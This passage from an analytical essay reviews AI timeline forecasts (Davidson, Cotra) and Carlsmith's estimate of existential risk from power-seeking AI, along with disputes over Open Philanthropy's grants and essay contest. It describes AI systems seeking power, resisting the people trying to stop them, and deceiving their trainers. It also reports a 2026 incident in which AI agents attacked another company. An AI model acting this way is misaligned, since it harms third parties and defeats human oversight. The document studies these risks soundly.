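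Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it this century. He got this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that good enough AI arrives in time by a more than one in three chance that it then causes explosive growth. An appendix to the same report gives his actual estimate, about 30%, though people usually quote the 10% lower bound. He also thought there was at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the economy took 50 years to double.

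Davidson found extrapolation less convincing. Models like Roodman's imply that the economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, but it isn't. Davidson's simple alternative, which starts from actual recent growth, moved the median date for explosive growth from the early 2040s to 2093.

### What the economists made of it

In a 2018 survey, economists who forecast growth to 2100 gave explosive growth almost no chance. On average, they expected income per person to grow 2.1% a year, and none gave a probability of 10% or more to growth above 6%. Davidson replied that the survey showed them only twentieth-century data, didn't mention AI, and found that they rated their own expertise at six out of ten. These are fair reasons to discount the economists' confidence, but they don't support the opposite view.

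Davidson also asked economists to review his draft. The sharpest response came from Benjamin Jones, who had written on AI and growth. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones praised the report but called 30% growth "very unlikely".

Jones first addressed the argument that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might do it again. He objected that the ratio depends entirely on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. He thought history instead shows that growth can increase by about three percentage points. Davidson partly agreed, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth.

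Jones's main objection concerned bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity gains like this have made corn so cheap that farming, once about half of the American economy, is now a couple of per cent of it. The price of computation has fallen even faster, yet growth has not sped up. As some goods become cheap, the economy comes to consist mostly of things people still want but nobody has learned to do quickly. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anybody across town sooner, and an AI scientist who needs a larger particle collider would still have to wait for one.

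Davidson's first reply was that advanced AI could make the world 100 times richer without much new infrastructure, by letting everyone consume what people who spend $1 million a year consume now. At 30% growth this would take 18 years. It would be harder than he suggests, because much of that million goes on large houses, good locations and other people's time. His other example, AI experts in medicine, law, engineering or teaching, is stronger. They could be copied as often as needed and could talk human workers through practical jobs, and cities wouldn't have to be rebuilt first.

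Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, later quantified the disagreement over tasks that resist automation. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can move to the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half might raise the total gain to eightfold, but no further. Growth at 30% a year would reach that limit in eight years. A bottleneck of this size therefore allows a short burst of explosive growth, but sustaining it requires close to full automation.

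Regulation and the time it takes to mine materials and build things could also hold growth back. Davidson answered that only one country needs to remove the obstacles, and that the rest would then have a strong reason to copy it. Physical limits will end the process at some point, but that doesn't establish when. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but admitted he had spent "very little time" on the question, which is a considerable gap because the report's conclusion depends on it.

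The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for signs of approaching explosive growth in economic data. Five showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that it suggested explosive growth would begin around 2100. Davidson accepted this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, though the data ended in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

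The growth report left open how quickly AI would go from being useful to being able to do everything. In his 2023 report, Davidson measured this as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI.

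The length of this period matters for safety as well as economics. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs and study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead. He warns against waiting for AI's effects to appear in GDP, because dangerous abilities could arrive well before then.

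The calculation divides a distance by a speed. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, 20% automation would take 10³² FLOP and full automation 10³⁶, a distance of four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight possible. He had little evidence for this estimate. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people suggests a gap of about two.

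In Davidson's model, takeoff speed depends on a feedback loop in which a larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks. Some of these tasks are in chip design and algorithm research, so both fields move faster, and the next run gets more effective compute for the same money. Automation in the rest of the economy also raises output, which leaves more money for the next run. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative chip research produces about five doublings in FLOP per dollar, and that the equivalent return for algorithms is about 1.25 doublings.

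| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple model | 8 years |
| Growing human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same, plus AI's help with research and growth | 5 years |
| The median once all the inputs vary | 3 years |

AI's help more than halves the time. The last reduction comes partly from cases in which AGI is easy to build, where the gap is small and companies can cross most of it just by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. The simulations took less than ten months in 10% of cases and more than 12 years in another 10%. Davidson's own median, after allowing for what the model omits, was also three years. He expected AI to far surpass human ability within another year.

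With the same assumptions about how much computation AGI needs, the model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the median from Cotra's framework. The difference comes mainly from larger spending and from AI speeding up its own development.

Critics disagreed about whether the report's dates were too early or too late. Kannegieter reviewed it at length and gave Davidson five arguments for later dates, which Davidson encouraged Kannegieter to publish. Others thought 10³⁶ FLOP was far too high. Kokotajlo, who had already reached a much earlier date than Cotra by changing her spreadsheet, used 3 × 10²⁹, more than a million times less.

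So far, events have favoured the critics who thought the dates should be earlier. Davidson, like Cotra, assumed that algorithms double in efficiency only every two and a half years, and warned that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Crox's rerun with newer inputs, described in the previous section, gave 2030. If takeoff still lasts three years, AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work should exist by about 2027. Davidson estimated that such systems could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if every firm that would profit from them used them.

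### Acceleration without new chips

Davidson has since focused on the software half of the loop. In an interview with Pethokoukis, *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, he said its appeal is that "you don't have to do anything at all in the physical world." A better algorithm can run on existing chips the same day, whereas chip factories take years to build.

The argument was already implicit in Davidson's 2023 estimate for algorithms. If AI systems do all the research, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the total research done more than doubles efficiency, each round adds more researchers than the last, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Davidson estimated 1.25 doublings in efficiency per doubling of research, which is only slightly above the threshold of one, and he called one of the figures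 behind the estimate "shaky". Researchers also need chips for experiments, and more of them sharing the same chips could have to wait their turn.

Other groups have rebuilt different parts of the model. The AI Futures Project kept the research loop in its forecasts based on METR's time horizons. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investors decide how much to spend on AI based on expected returns and pay a penalty for expanding too fast, which partly addresses Jones's complaint about the cost of replacing old equipment.

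## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, and the dispute over funding

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts would matter much less to a grantmaker if AI were sure to be safe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a probability of about 5% that people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

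### An argument in six steps

Carlsmith thinks building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". People often support this by pointing out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. He finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a lot of say in how they build AI.

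Carlsmith argues that agents have an incentive to seek power because money, computing power and freedom from interference usually help them get more of whatever they want. An AI system with the wrong objective might therefore resist the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world that is good enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people. A chess program makes plans, but its model doesn't include people who could unplug it.

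The table lists Carlsmith's six premises and the probability he gave each. For comparison, it also includes a more pessimistic set of probabilities and those of Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Lifland | Pessimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 95% |
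| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 70% |
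| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** | **32%** |

Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true. The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.05.

AI timelines have little effect on the total. Someone who is certain that APS systems will exist by 2070, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets only about 8%. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% instead gives about 12%. Lifland gave the first and last premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith. Most of the sixfold difference between their totals comes from the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and whether people could stop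 power-seeking AI once it had begun to do serious damage.

Unlike many earlier writers on AI risk, Carlsmith didn't assume that AI abilities would rise very suddenly or that one system would dominate the world. He allowed that many systems could collectively take power. His 5% estimate covered only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power, not the total risk from AI. Lifland put the chance of that kind of catastrophe at 30%, and the chance of any catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

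Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note saying that the estimate was now above 10%.

### What reviewers could check

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft. Carlsmith published their comments, with his responses, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included academic philosophers, a software engineer on an AI research team and a computer scientist, the last two anonymous. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form. Most reviewers gave their own probability for each premise, which shows where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

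Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low, while the philosopher David Thorstad thought it was far too high. Thorstad argued that power may well be useful to an AI system, but that this doesn't make the system likely to seek so much power that it disempowers everyone. Carlsmith treats these as separate claims, which is why his fourth and fifth premises have their own probabilities. But if Thorstad is right, those probabilities should be much smaller.

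In 2023 Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters. They answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about whether dividing the argument into stages had distorted their answers.

The extra question was a good idea, because reviewers who assign probabilities to the same six premises can all make the same mistake. Their answers are useful evidence of how much informed people disagree, but weaker evidence of whether Carlsmith divided the problem well.

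### Do more steps make a risk look smaller?

Yudkowsky thinks Carlsmith committed what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing everything that must happen for a claim they doubt to come true, giving each stage a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The product is small for almost any subject. Six stages at 80% each give 26%, and they would have to average about 89% to reach even odds.

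Soares pointed out that people are reluctant to give several premises in a row a 95% probability, because doing so feels overconfident. He also thought it more natural to ask how many ways things could go wrong than how many things must all go wrong together.

The premises are also hard to judge in sequence, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The fifth assumes that companies have deployed AI systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Safety measures would already have failed badly by then, so a probability based on how competent people seem today would be too low. But the probability could also reasonably move the other way, because that much damage would be a strong warning, and Carlsmith devotes part of the report to how people might respond to such warnings.

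Carlsmith expected the objection, discussed the dangers of multi-step arguments in the report, and added an appendix meant to guard against some of them. Separate steps can also help, because a vivid story about AI takeover can seem more likely than it is when it has a lot of detail, and putting a number on each part is a way to check it. The objection is a reason to distrust a low total, but finding the right total still requires arguing about the third and fifth premises.

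Lifland's version of the complaint was that Carlsmith's premises encourage a reader to imagine particular systems and ask whether they would cause a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there might be. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that takes over, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did. Lifland thought people should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system, much as good players of a strategy board game look for positions from which they can expect to win.

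Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought that estimating the probability of a good future in general was too broad a task, since that would also depend on misuse of well-behaved AI and on dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that the report didn't need to cover those, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent the obvious catastrophes.

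Recent evidence makes the middle premises look more plausible, though it doesn't settle the fifth. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models had been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Cotra helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

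### Did the estimates control the grants?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He accused Open Philanthropy of having let bad forecasts control its funding, and asked readers to refute the charge. His two examples were Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median was about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he called a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". He recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organisation's views, and that views of this sort would decide whether MIRI got funding.

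Yudkowsky said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk above 10% had real power over substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that the organisation had tolerated dissent would not be enough, he said.

Some defenders of Open Philanthropy conceded part of the charge. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that, if you had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020, a 30-year median and a 10% risk would be about right. But the researcher doubted that those beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually concentrate on scenarios in which AI comes early and the danger is high, which are the ones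 they can most easily influence. When the researcher once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for their view on a question, the employee refused to give it so that grantees wouldn't simply adopt it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a similar argument in more detail. He had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky named. His best evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 claim about 2036, which Karnofsky had called important to how highly he prioritized AI risk. Shlegeris also said that he had found Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and that most people working on these grants thought the risk was higher.

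Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, accepted that his old timelines might count as bad. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, but by the time of the dispute he gave better than even odds by about 2031. He didn't accept that bad forecasts must have led to bad grants. He said a 10–50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

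He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, and some seemed to treat the amount given away as a measure of success.

Yudkowsky had blamed "Oxford EAs" (effective altruists around the university) as well as Open Philanthropy. This part of the charge was poorly supported. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to plot their probabilities for when AGI would arrive. The eight medians, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034 three times, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, admitted that his own timelines had been wrong, but said that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra had estimated in her report.

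The part of the charge about Open Philanthropy's public position is harder to dismiss. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, for fear of attracting people who would see AI's importance and miss its danger. Another, citing Open Philanthropy's own account of a grant to MIRI, said it could have given between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. Both stories suggest that Open Philanthropy's public position was more cautious than some of the thinking behind it, though neither shows that the forecasts decided anything.

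There are a few public counterexamples. Carlsmith's revision to above 10% came six months before ChatGPT, and the basic model for Davidson's takeoff report, with its earlier dates, existed by December 2021. The general defence did not persuade Yudkowsky, who compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as someone else is getting the passengers to the lifeboats. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of those who replied, saw the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but thought their authors had underestimated how hard it is to keep what you believe independent of what your funders and friends like to hear.

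The evidence offered suggests that Yudkowsky was roughly right about what the organisation seemed to believe and probably wrong about how it chose grants. But nearly all of that evidence is recollection, much of it from people who made the grants or benefited from them. Nobody reviewed each grant to see whether a funder with shorter timelines would have changed it.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

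Yudkowsky made the easily checked claim that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, it gave all the prize money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

The contest opened in March 2023 with questions about when AGI would arrive and the risk of catastrophe if it did. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays that could influence the judges. The judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and awarded $225,000 to six of them, which Schukraft (2023) listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

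| Winner | Prize | Main claim | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years | Longer timelines |
| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities that defeats safety methods | Lower risk |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that deceives its trainers is less than 1% likely by default | Lower risk |
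| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparisons with past events give a starting estimate for AI takeover | Mixed |
| Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe | Lower risk, for one method |
| Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty at each stage makes low-risk outcomes more likely | Lower risk |

Yudkowsky was mostly right, since five of the six essays, which won $187,500 in total, argued in the direction he described, although only one of those five was about timelines. The exception was Zach Freitas-Groff's essay, whose comparisons gave average probabilities of roughly 16–26% that AI would take control of the resources people control now. Writing it led him to think that AI was more important, and human extinction less likely, than he had believed.

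None of the winning essays argued mainly for earlier dates or higher risk. Hobbhahn's critique of Cotra's model did not win a prize, and a commenter on the results singled it out as a neglected essay.

Schukraft had already answered a similar complaint in 2023. He said the judges had wanted the best challenges to their views, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. He added that the essays hadn't ended up "moving our views a ton". But a judge who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2043 could be too low as well as too high, and Schukraft treated scepticism as the natural kind of challenge. The judges may have found the sceptical essays better, and Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

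Like Carlsmith, Bates broke the risk into stages and multiplied their probabilities, but he combined other people's estimates for each stage. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, objected that this treated the estimates as independent. People who expect trouble at one stage tend to expect it at the others too, and combining their answers with those of optimists at each stage hides that pattern. Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall estimate first, then combined those.

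Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than Open Philanthropy did. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters could sense which kind of disagreement their funder wanted. But Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, which ended in October 2022, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. The institute might still have hoped for the money, but underestimating AI progress by so much was unlikely to please a funder that already thought most people underestimated it.
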